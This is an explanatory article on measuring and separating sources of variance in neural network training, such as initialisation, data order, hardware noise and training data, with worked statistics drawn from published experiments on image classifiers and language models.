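Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also removes prediction noise. Miller advises against using it for this because it changes the behaviour. At temperature zero, a model that had a 40 per cent chance of refusing each prompt would never refuse, and one that had a 60 per cent chance would always refuse. This 20-point gap between two seeds would grow to 100 points, while a gap between 10 and 40 per cent would disappear.

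### When every run answers the same prompts

Most experiments test all runs on the same prompts. If the models' outputs are also deterministic, retesting a model gives exactly the same score. The standard deviation of 5 points then comes entirely from real differences between the runs on these 100 prompts, so subtracting 4 points of sampling noise would be a mistake.

Usually, however, the researcher cares about a whole class of requests, and the 100 prompts are only a sample. A run may have a high refusal rate only because it refuses a few borderline prompts that happen to be in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that nobody can measure data noise directly on a fixed set of questions. But researchers can use the individual answers from many runs to estimate indirectly how far the differences between runs would carry over to new prompts.

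Keller Jordan derived the method in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Let *e*ᵢ be the fraction of runs that refuse prompt *i*. If refusing one prompt made a run no more likely to refuse another, the variance of the scores would be the sum of *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ) over all prompts, divided by *n*². A larger variance means that the runs that refuse one prompt tend to refuse others too, as they would if some runs were more cautious in general. Jordan's estimate of the real variance is

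*n*/(*n* − 1) × [variance of the scores − Σ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)/*n*²]

The estimate is right on average whether or not the errors are independent, provided that the prompts are a random sample of the class.

Suppose that every run refuses 10 of the 100 prompts, no run refuses 70 of them, and half of the runs refuse each of the remaining 20. The average rate is again 20 per cent. Only the last 20 prompts contribute to the sum, which is 20 × 0.25/10,000 = 0.0005, or 5 squared points. Subtracting this from the observed 25 and taking the square root leaves a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If a fifth of the runs refused each of the 100 prompts instead, the formula would subtract 16 and leave 3 points, as before. The coin-toss formula therefore removes too much when the runs agree on most prompts.

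### Classifiers that differ only on the test set

Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing.

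Across runs, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Independent errors would have produced 0.145. From the small excess, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.033 points for accuracy on the distribution from which the test images were drawn. Errors were also nearly independent on a pair of difficult images. One was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and the other in 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs should have classified both correctly, and 21.83 per cent did.

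These runs are equally good on average, but whether a given run recognises the first of the two images depends on chance. The average doesn't show this variation because the gains and losses on thousands of images cancel out. The seed therefore hardly affects overall accuracy on photographs of this kind, though it can change whether a model classifies a particular hard image correctly.

Jordan also explained why scores still vary on the test set. Networks from repeated runs are roughly calibrated as a group. For example, among images that 30 to 40 per cent of the networks label as cats, about 30 to 40 per cent are cats. For a problem with two classes, calibration implies a test-set variance of about half the error rate divided by the number of test examples, even if all runs are equally good. An error rate of 10 per cent on 1,000 examples therefore gives a standard deviation of about 0.7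 percentage points. The formula closely matched the variance across runs on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

Jordan's estimates below show that errors were not always close to independent. An epoch is one pass through the training data. BERT-base and BERT-large are two sizes of an older language model, fine-tuned here to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Models and test | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimate for the distribution behind it |
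|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.118 points | 0.034 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

After short training, and in the unstable fine-tuning of BERT-large, most of the variation in test scores came from real differences between the trained models. Training several copies of BERT-large and keeping the best would therefore produce a better model. Doing the same with BERT-base would mostly select a copy that happened to score well on that test set.

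The finding also did not hold on test images unlike those in training. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on a set of sketches, and the estimated real standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. On two other unfamiliar sets, it was about 0.18 points. The same networks can thus be almost interchangeable on cases like the training data (in-distribution) but differ measurably on cases that depart from it systematically (out-of-distribution).

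### Equal accuracy in training, different rules outside it

The gap can be far larger when the training data fit more than one rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every false string failed both conditions, so a model could get every label right by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but the wrong order. A model that relies on counting labels them all true and scores 0 per cent, while one that checks the nesting scores 100 per cent.

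All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. On the out-of-distribution test, 66 of them (24 per cent) scored exactly zero and 10 per cent scored 90 or higher. Much of this spread came from design choices, so it does not measure the seed's effect. Of the models that scored zero, 61 had only one layer, and no one-layer model learned to check the nesting.

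To isolate chance, Li and colleagues trained each of 18 designs from five initialisations, crossed with three data orders. The ranges of scores across three initialisations looked similar to the ranges across the three data orders. Changing only the initialisation or only the data order often moved the out-of-distribution score by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. The comparison is rough, because a range over three runs is a noisy measure of spread and, like a total effect, includes any interaction between initialisation and data order. It does show that neither factor was negligible, and that a test on familiar strings would have missed the effects of both.

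The training data also contributed to this. Li and colleagues made the data consistent with more than one rule, so the model's design and random seed determined which one it learned. Adding strings with equal numbers but the wrong order, labelled false, would have penalised counting and probably removed much of the variation between seeds.

### Two-peaked outcomes

When runs settle on one rule or another, their scores gather around two values with few in between. Suppose that a fraction *q* of runs scores about *b* and the rest about *a*. Apart from the small spread within each group, the variance is

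*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*)²

If half of the models never refuse and half always do, the average refusal rate is 50 per cent and the standard deviation is 50 points, although no model refuses about half of the time. If 5 per cent of the models always refuse and the others never do, the standard deviation is about 22 points. It is the same if 95 per cent always refuse and the others never do, so you cannot tell from the standard deviation alone whether a fault is rare or nearly universal.

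Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such distributions in several tasks. In one, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent exam questions, all 80 models scored at about the guessing level or better.

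The seed's effect on the score was therefore small with few exam questions, large with a moderate number and smaller again with many, so data and seed interact. The mixture set the probability that a run would learn the format, and with the 10 per cent mixture the seed determined which runs did. One variance averaged over all the mixtures would describe none of them well. Randomising two layers takes less compute than pretraining from scratch but only approximates it, so the exact percentages may not hold for full pretraining. However, Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in small models they trained from scratch.

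A strict score can itself create peaks. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with a probability of 90 per cent, independently, it gets the whole answer right 1.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per digit, it succeeds 67 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with continuous measures of error, and the two groups remained, both in the exam task and in one where small models added long numbers. The models' general training loss had a single smooth peak across seeds, so it would not have revealed the two groups.

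In such cases, showing every run's score, in a histogram or as separate points, is better than giving a mean and standard deviation. For the addition task, Zhao and colleagues reported the fraction of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs. These two numbers distinguish a change in how often training succeeds from a change in how well the successful models perform. It is best to fix the threshold before looking at the scores. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the scores depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, can check whether the two groups could be due to chance.

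If one seed in twenty produces a given outcome, five runs miss it 77 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

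## How to separate initialisation from data order and hardware noise

Most of the spreads in the previous section came from changing the seed, which usually changes both the starting weights and the data order. To measure the effect of the starting weights, an experimenter has to change them and keep everything else the same. The result is easy to misread, because in many networks changing any one source of randomness produces about as much variation as changing all of them.

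### One stream of random numbers for each source

If a training program draws all its random numbers from a single generator, changing the network can also change the data order. For example, the program may draw the starting weights first and use the next numbers in the sequence to shuffle the data. Adding a layer then uses up more numbers, so the shuffle starts later in the sequence and produces a different order. The experimenter can prevent this by using a separate generator, with its own seed, for initialisation, for data order, and for each other source of randomness, such as dropout or random changes to the training images.

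Each seed is worth testing before the main runs to confirm that it controls only what its name suggests. The program can save a checksum of the starting weights (a short number that changes if any weight changes) and a list of the examples in the first few batches. Changing the initialisation seed should change only the checksum, and changing the order seed should change only the list.

With initialisation and data order as the two sources of interest, the experiment needs four sets of runs.

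| Runs | Initialisation | Data order | What the variance of the scores estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-seed control | fixed | fixed | hardware noise |
| Initialisation only | varied | fixed | total effect of initialisation |
| Order only | fixed | varied | total effect of data order |
| Both | varied | varied | whole variance |

The same-seed control repeats one run with every seed unchanged. If the final weights are bit-for-bit identical, the hardware adds no noise. If they differ, the experimenter needs enough repeats to measure how much the scores vary.

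The main effect of each source is then the whole variance minus the total effect of the other.

Testing initialisations with a single data order is not enough, because the spread across initialisations may depend on the data order. Suppose that refusal rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across initialisations with one data order, and 6 points with another. The variances are 4 and 36, and their average is 20. Using only the first order would give a fifth of the average variance, while using only the second would give nearly twice the average. A crossed design varies both seeds efficiently. Training with every combination of five initialisations and five data orders takes 25 runs, and every run helps estimate both total effects.

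### When hardware noise alone produces the whole spread

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time in a small image classifier, training 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each condition. One source was cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations, which normally runs in a fast mode whose results vary slightly between executions. This variation has no seed, so a user can only switch it on or off. In one test it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 per cent, and switching it off slowed the operations by about 15 per cent.

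| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| cuDNN only | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02 points, so any differences between the rows are small. Rounding differences in the hardware library had about as much effect as replacing every starting weight.

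Given this result, if an experimenter left cuDNN in its fast mode and varied only the initialisation, the scores would spread about as widely as they do with every seed fixed. Subtracting the hardware variance would leave almost nothing, and the experimenter might conclude that the starting weights are irrelevant, although changing them alone is enough to produce the whole spread without any hardware noise. In such a case, the experimenter has to switch off the hardware noise rather than just measure it.

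### Jordan's three seeds

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan used separate seeds for initialisation, data order and random changes to the images, and trained networks on CIFAR-10 for different lengths of time, with 4,000 runs per condition. After one epoch, varying all three seeds gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.33 percentage points, and varying any one alone gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.38 points when only the initialisation varied and 0.45 when all three did. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, too close to distinguish even with 4,000 runs per condition. Varying only the data order, or only the changes to the images, also produced about as much spread as varying all three.

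Earlier studies, which Jordan summarises, disagree about whether initialisation or data order matters more, and the length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Fort and colleagues found that data order affected predictions less than initialisation did in networks trained with a low learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the initialisation made predictions more consistent, whereas fixing the order did not. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* reported a larger effect for data order. A ranking of these sources of variation from one training procedure may therefore not apply to another.

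Three sources can each produce all of the variance if their effects depend on one another, as a simpler case with two coins shows. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the score is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. The variance of the score is 1/4 when both coins vary, and it is still 1/4 when one coin always lands heads and only the other varies. Each coin therefore has a total effect of 100 per cent. But knowing how one coin landed does not help to predict the score, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

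After 64 epochs, Jordan's networks fit the same pattern with three sources. If each source has a total effect of 100 per cent, the other two explain none of the variance, separately or together, so all of it comes from the three-way interaction. This assumes that the spread would be the same if the seeds were fixed at other values. If so, no initialisation is good or bad in itself, because a new data order would change which initialisations did best.

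### Why a tiny change is enough

Jordan also trained pairs of networks with the same seeds, but multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of the test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the figures were 7.0 to 7.5 per cent and about 8.5 per cent respectively. Making the change later in training had less effect. Changing only the first batch of data, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect to changing one weight.

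Summers and Dinneen made an even smaller change, altering one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Across 100 such runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6 per cent of test images, nearly the same as in the table above. In one pair, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but the gap had narrowed to about 0.1 points by the end of training.

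The difference grows because each training step computes its corrections from the current weights. Two networks with slightly different weights therefore receive slightly different corrections, which can push the weights further apart. If every step enlarged the difference by 7 per cent, it would be about 330 million times larger after 290 steps, or roughly three epochs in this experiment. Once the difference is large enough to affect predictions, it no longer matters much whether it came from the initialisation, the data order or the rounding.

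A network with no hidden layer doesn't show this instability. With the usual measure of error, a suitable training procedure always brings such a linear model to its lowest possible error. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, no test predictions changed. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.28 points.

The sensitivity also persists after the beginning of training. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let a source of randomness vary. The final results varied nearly as much as when the source varied from the start, and this variation shrank only gradually as they delayed the change further. The initialisation is thus one of many early disturbances that could have changed a run's result.

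It is less certain how widely this holds. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a small language model of an older design, where changing one bit caused as much variation in perplexity as a new initialisation. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly, two networks that initially differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30 per cent of images, compared with 0.56 per cent when all sources of randomness varied. Changing one bit therefore did not always have as much effect as changing the seed, even in small classifiers.

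### A worked example from a language model

*Pre-training under infinite compute* gives the necessary figures for a language model with 300 million parameters. It trained five models for each condition on 200 million tokens of web text and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next token, on held-out text. Every epoch used the same random data order, and most jobs were deterministic to the last bit.

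| What varied | Standard deviation of loss | Variance, in millionths | Percentage of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.008207 | 67.4 | 100% |
| Initialisation only | 0.007605 | 57.8 | 86% |
| Data order only | 0.007213 | 52.0 | 77% |

The paper reports only the standard deviations. The shares that follow are our arithmetic from those figures. Squaring the standard deviations gives total effects of 86 per cent for initialisation and 77 per cent for data order. Subtracting each from the whole gives the other factor's main effect:

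initialisation: 100 − 77 = 23 per cent

data order: 100 − 86 = 14 per cent

interaction: 100 − 23 − 14 = 63 per cent

These shares illustrate the method but are far too uncertain to describe language models in general. With five runs, the standard deviation for "both" could be between about 0.005 and 0.024. If the initialisation-only figure had been 0.0083 instead of 0.0076, the estimated main effect of data order would have been negative. With separate sets of runs, distinguishing a variance ratio of 0.86 from 1 would take more than 600 runs per condition. The paper also appears to have fixed the other seed at only one value when varying each seed alone. The figures do suggest, as the paper concludes, that either source alone can produce most of the variation.

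The paper also averaged the outputs of several models, which improves predictions only if the models make different errors. Varying either seed alone gave most of the benefit of varying both. New data orders helped slightly more than new initialisations, even though changing the initialisation produced a slightly larger spread in loss. With so few models this may be chance, but models with the same loss can make quite different errors, so the two measures need not agree.

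### Image generators, where hardware noise hardly affected the score

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found a case where a small disturbance was not enough. They trained SiT image generators on ImageNet photographs. These models learn to turn random noise into images, and training mixes fresh noise into the photographs at every step. This training noise is a third source of variation, besides initialisation and data order. They scored the generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs. Lower is better, and the average here was about 35.

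Each condition had 24 or 25 training runs. Generating images also requires random numbers, so Dufour and colleagues scored every network ten times with different sampling seeds and averaged the scores.

| What varied | Standard deviation of FID | Variance as a percentage of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | 59% |
| Initialisation only | 0.294 | 45% |
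| Data order only | 0.221 | 25% |
| Nothing (same-seed control) | 0.047 | 1% |

The paper reports percentages of the standard deviation: 77, 67 and 51 for the three sources. Squaring them gives the percentages of variance in the table, which add up to 129. Total effects can add up to more than 100 because they count interactions more than once. But a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs can easily be a fifth too high or a quarter too low, so the excess is weak evidence of an interaction.

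In the same-seed control, rounding differences on the graphics processors still changed the networks. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size, and by 33 per cent in one run. The FID hardly changed, and much of the remaining 0.047 spread may come from sampling, since the average of ten scores has a sampling error of about 0.04. In Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, by contrast, hardware noise produced nearly the whole spread.

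The reason for this contrast is unclear. FID describes a whole set of images, so changes to individual images may cancel out, but that cannot be the full explanation because new seeds did change the FID. Perhaps the rounding differences never grew into the kind a new seed makes, even over 400,000 training steps. The size of hardware noise in one kind of network is a poor guide to its size in another, so each study needs its own same-seed control.

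Dufour and colleagues also crossed 10 initialisations with 15 combinations of data order and training noise. Two of the 150 runs failed. Averaged over the combinations, the initialisations ranged from 34.49 to 35.27. The initialisation with the best average came first with only 5 of the 15 combinations, and the one with the worst average came last with 8. The rankings of the initialisations under different combinations had an average correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. But a combination that worked well with one initialisation was no more likely than chance to work well with another.

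The crossed experiment fits poorly with the one-at-a-time results. If the combinations of order and noise have almost no consistent effect of their own, varying only the initialisation should produce nearly all of the variance, but it produced 45 per cent. That figure came from 25 runs with a single fixed combination, and other combinations may allow a much wider spread between initialisations. The crossed experiment covers 15 combinations, so it is the better guide to the interaction.

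Across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps, the standard deviation of FID between training seeds stayed at about 1 to 2 per cent of the average.

### Whether training erases the initialisation

Initialisations can differ in scale as well as in their random values, so doubling every random weight gives a different initialisation from the same seed. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied this scale from 0.1 to 2.5 in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the accuracy of ten seeds at each scale and recorded the gap between the best and worst averages. They say a network has "forgotten" the scale if this gap is close to zero. Averaging removes most of the chance differences between seeds, so the gap mainly measures the effect of scale.

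With a low learning rate and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of adjusting weights one batch at a time, the gap was 26.5 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although the networks got at least 99.5 per cent of the training images right at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of SGD reduced it to 0.0 and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy.

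Part of the difference comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the decay setting is *λ* and the learning rate at step *k* is *η*ₖ, the step multiplies each weight by about 1 − *λη*ₖ before adding its correction. The fraction of the starting weights that remains after many steps is therefore roughly

exp(−*λ* × Σ *η*ₖ)

About 5 per cent remains when *λ* times the sum of the learning rates reaches 3. SGD had a gap of only 0.3 points with ten times the original learning rate and strong weight decay.

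Das and colleagues link the erasure in SGD without weight decay to a different sum, Σ *η*ₖ² divided by the batch size. A learning rate ten times lower makes this sum grow a hundred times more slowly, and larger batches slow it further. This helps explain why thousands of extra epochs at a low learning rate made so little difference.

The seed still matters when training erases the effect of the initialisation scale. Jordan's classifiers also used a high learning rate and weight decay, yet changing one weight by a tenth of a per cent altered about 5 per cent of their predictions. The two results are compatible because a larger scale shifts many runs in the same direction, which changes average accuracy, while a new random draw at the same scale mostly changes which images a network gets wrong, not how many. A developer can therefore have good reason to ignore the scale in a well-tuned procedure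 and still be unable to predict how the next model will classify a difficult image.

### Language models with separate seeds

The PolyPythia suite includes 160-million-parameter models in which only the initialisation or only the data order changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) analysed three runs of each kind, along with runs in which both changed and models of other sizes, 18 configurations in total.

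They asked which kinds of text moved a model towards its own final weights. If *θ*ₜ is the list of weights before a training step and *θ** the list at the end of the run, the influence of that step is

‖*θ** − *θ*ₜ‖² − ‖*θ** − *θ*ₜ₊₁‖²

A training step's influence is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the final weights. A step that moves the model away from them has a negative influence. Nishida and colleagues split this influence among the examples in a batch and estimated it from saved copies of the model. Literary text was more closely aligned with the path to the final weights early in training, and text on science and technology became more closely aligned later. This shift was broadly consistent across the configurations.

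The general timing therefore seems not to depend on one particular initialisation or data order. But the study doesn't measure how much of the variance in the models' behaviour comes from each. It compares each run with that run's own final weights, so two runs could show the same shift from literature to science and still answer a question differently. Three runs would also be too few to compare the spreads, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Other researchers can use the saved models to score a behaviour of their choice without repeating the training.

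### Seeds that change more or less than their names suggest

Even a well-designed comparison fails if the seed does not control what the experimenter thinks it controls. The code for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* did not pass the seed to the part of the program that shuffles the data, so every run used the same data order. The spread between these runs includes the effect of initialisation and dropout at that order, but not the main effect of data order. How much this matters depends on the training procedure. In Jordan's experiment, fixing the data order and image augmentations would have hidden about a quarter of the variance after 4 epochs and almost none after 64.

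If the same seed controls both initialisation and data order, as it does by default in Hugging Face's *Trainer*, variation that a paper attributes to initialisation may come from data order instead.

In language models, a new order seed also changes the training examples if the program shuffles the documents before cutting the text into pieces. To avoid this, the experimenter can cut the text once, save the pieces and shuffle only those, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* did. To check that two seeds give the same pieces, one can compute a checksum for every piece under each seed, sort the two lists and confirm that they match. The training run also has to use the whole collection, because otherwise different seeds could train on different subsets of it.

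Fine-tuning adds another source of confusion because most of the starting weights come from pretraining and are the same in every run. When researchers fine-tune BERT-base to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, they typically add an output layer with about 1,500 random weights to a model that already has some 110 million, and the "initialisation seed" controls only the new weights. The spread in results across seeds therefore measures how much the new layer's starting values matter for this one pretrained model. It does not measure how much the results would change if pretraining had begun from other weights.

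Some fine-tuning methods keep the pretrained weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. LoRA, a common example, adds pairs of matrices. One matrix in each pair usually starts with random values and the other with zeros, so before the first training step the model's outputs match the pretrained model's, whatever the seed. The seed does affect how the weights change during training. If fine-tuning adds no weights, nothing is initialised at random, and any difference between "initialisation seeds" must come from the data order, dropout or the hardware.

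## How to compare the effect of data content with the effect of the seed

A change of data can be anything from one altered sentence to a different language. Before comparing its effect with the seed's, an experimenter has to say what kind of change "different data" means. There are four common ones:

- Redraw the training set, by taking a fresh random sample of documents from the same source.
- Change the corpus, or the filter that decides which documents from a source are good enough to keep.
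- Remove or add chosen documents, such as every conversation in which the assistant refuses a request.
- Change a single example.

Each way of changing the data answers a different question. Redrawing the training sample shows how much depends on which examples happened to be drawn, which is what "data" meant in the theoretical models of Lin and Dobriban. Comparing corpora helps a developer choose between them. Removing chosen documents tests whether a behaviour comes from them, and changing a single example shows what that example contributed.

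### One seed effect, five data shares

Suppose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds, whatever the training data, and that data and seed do not interact. The seed variance is then 9 squared percentage points. The figures below for the data are invented.

| How the data vary | Standard deviation between data sets | Variance | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example changed | 0.01 points | 0.0001 | 0.001% |
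| Redraws from one source | 0.5 points | 0.25 | 3% |
| With and without 1,000 chosen refusals | 3 points | 9 | 50% |
| Several filtered web corpora | 4 points | 16 | 64% |
| The same corpora plus some very cautious ones | 12 points | 144 | 94% |

Adding the cautious corpora raises the data's share from 64 to 94 per cent, although the seeds have the same effect as before. The rows need not come in this order, because a thousand well-chosen documents can easily change a refusal rate more than switching between two web corpora that contain hardly any refusals.

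Redrawing the training sample puts different documents in every batch, so it disturbs the course of training in the same way as a new data order. If a network is as sensitive as Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, training it on ten different samples from one seed will give ten different scores even when no sample is better than another. To find out whether some samples are better, the experimenter has to train on each sample from several seeds and compare the averages.

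### Twenty-five corpora with three seeds each

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public experiment that varies both data and seed. It trained 1,050 language models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. Each seed set both the initialisation and the data order. The corpora include well-known collections of web text, versions of one collection without its code or its Reddit posts, the same web pages under stricter and looser quality filters, and mixtures of two collections in different proportions. Many of the corpora are therefore closely related, so data's share of the variation across these models reflects the choices that developers of web corpora usually face. We can infer little from it about, for example, a corpus of legal judgments.

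Magnusson and colleagues tested whether experiments with small models can predict which corpus is best for a larger model. They ranked the corpora by the small models' scores, then checked the order of each pair against the ranking at 1 billion parameters, which they based on the average of three seeds and treated as correct. The ranking from models with 150 million parameters put about 80 per cent of the pairs in the right order.

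Seeds are one reason for the mistakes. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tests. Suppose one corpus is truly 2 points better than another, and both have a seed standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, and the worse corpus scores higher 24 per cent of the time. If we average three seeds for each corpus, that falls to 11 per cent.

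Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar amount of noise when comparing network designs. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text, changing the initialisation, the order of the data or both could change accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Papers at this scale often report gains of about 2 points for a new design, which may be due to the seed alone. Allen-Zhu therefore compared designs on artificial tasks, where the training data are unlimited and each task tests one skill. This makes differences between designs easier to see, but it does not measure how much the seed matters on ordinary text.

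For each test, Magnusson and colleagues also calculated two quantities that come close to a variance ratio. "Noise" is the standard deviation over three seeds, averaged over the corpora, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the corpora's average scores. The ratio of data variance to seed variance is then roughly

(spread² − noise²/3)/noise²

The subtraction removes the differences that three-seed averages would show by chance. If the spread were twice the noise, the ratio would be about 3.7. The formula is approximate because the square of an average standard deviation is slightly less than the average variance.

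Small models can rank corpora reliably on a test either because the seed makes little difference to scores or because the corpora's scores are far apart. The first was true of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and the second of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The ratio between the two effects doesn't distinguish these cases on its own, but the difference matters to someone who has already chosen a corpus and wants to know how the next run will turn out.

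### Why a signal-to-noise ratio is not a data-to-seed ratio

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the DataDecide models to work out which tests are good for comparing corpora. It divides a test's signal by its noise. The signal is the gap between the best and the worst model's scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) of a single run, again divided by the average. Because the noise comes from a single run, this ratio does not compare data variance with seed variance.

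This signal-to-noise ratio resembles a variance ratio only after it is adjusted for the number of corpora and squared. The gap between the best and worst corpora grows with the number of corpora, and for 25 draws from a normal distribution it averages 3.9 standard deviations. So 25 equally good corpora would still have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.9 if their scores varied as much as the checkpoints of one run. For models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 11.8 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Dividing by 3.9 and squaring gives a variance ratio of about 9. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the signal-to-noise ratio was 1.9, which is below 3.9 and so is no evidence that the corpora differed.

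The other problem is that variation between checkpoints is different from variation between seeds. To compare them, Heineman and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores were noisier between checkpoints were also noisier between initialisations (*R*² = 0.82) and between data orders (*R*² = 0.86). This justifies using checkpoints, which need no extra training runs, to find out which tests are noisy. But the two kinds of noise can be highly correlated and still differ in size. If the standard deviation between seeds were three times that between checkpoints on every test, the correlation would be perfect, but a data-to-seed variance ratio calculated from checkpoints would be nine times too high.

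Heineman and colleagues also scored the same models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of counting correct answers. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. The choice of corpus had affected the models' mathematics, but models of this size get so few problems completely right that accuracy barely reflected the difference. A data share can therefore be small because the score is too coarse to show what the data changed.

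### A data-to-seed ratio, step by step

Published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate a ratio from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They asked how far a corpus's word frequencies predict a model's scores. If *Q*(*w*) is the frequency of word *w* in a test and *P*(*w*) its frequency in the corpus, their measure of mismatch, unigram cross-entropy, is

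−Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*)

The mismatch is small if the words of the test are common in the corpus. It ignores word order altogether.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues took two large web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and selected training documents from each by four rules. One rule chose documents at random. The other three looked for documents that resembled seven particular tests: DSIR by counts of words and word pairs, BETR by a neural network's measure of similarity, and the UCE-filter by keeping the 20 per cent of documents that most reduced the mismatch. They trained models on 70 billion tokens of each selection, using the same three seed numbers every time. These are the average accuracies on the seven tests for models with 1.34 billion parameters trained on DCLM:

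| Selection rule | Average over three seeds | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.85% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| DSIR | 59.85% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| UCE-filter | 62.49% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BETR | 62.96% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The calculation has four steps, and the arithmetic is ours:

1. The average of the four seed variances is 0.21 squared points.
2. The sample variance of the four averages is 4.00.
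3. Subtracting a third of the seed variance, as in the DataDecide formula, leaves 4.00 − 0.21/3 = 3.93 for the selection rule.
4. The ratio is 3.93/0.21, or about 19, which gives the data 95 per cent of the variance.

The variance attributed to the seed here includes any interaction between the seed and the selection rule, because separating the two would require the score of each run. The ratio is also very uncertain because it is based on four rules and three seeds. If we treat the rules as a random sample of possible rules and the scores as normally distributed, the ratio's 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 270.

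The same steps give these ratios for the other models, and for four tests that the selection rules did not target:

| Corpus and model size | Seven targeted tests | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34 billion | 19 | 16 |
| DCLM, 3.33 billion | 44 | 57 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34 billion | 11 | 3.4 |
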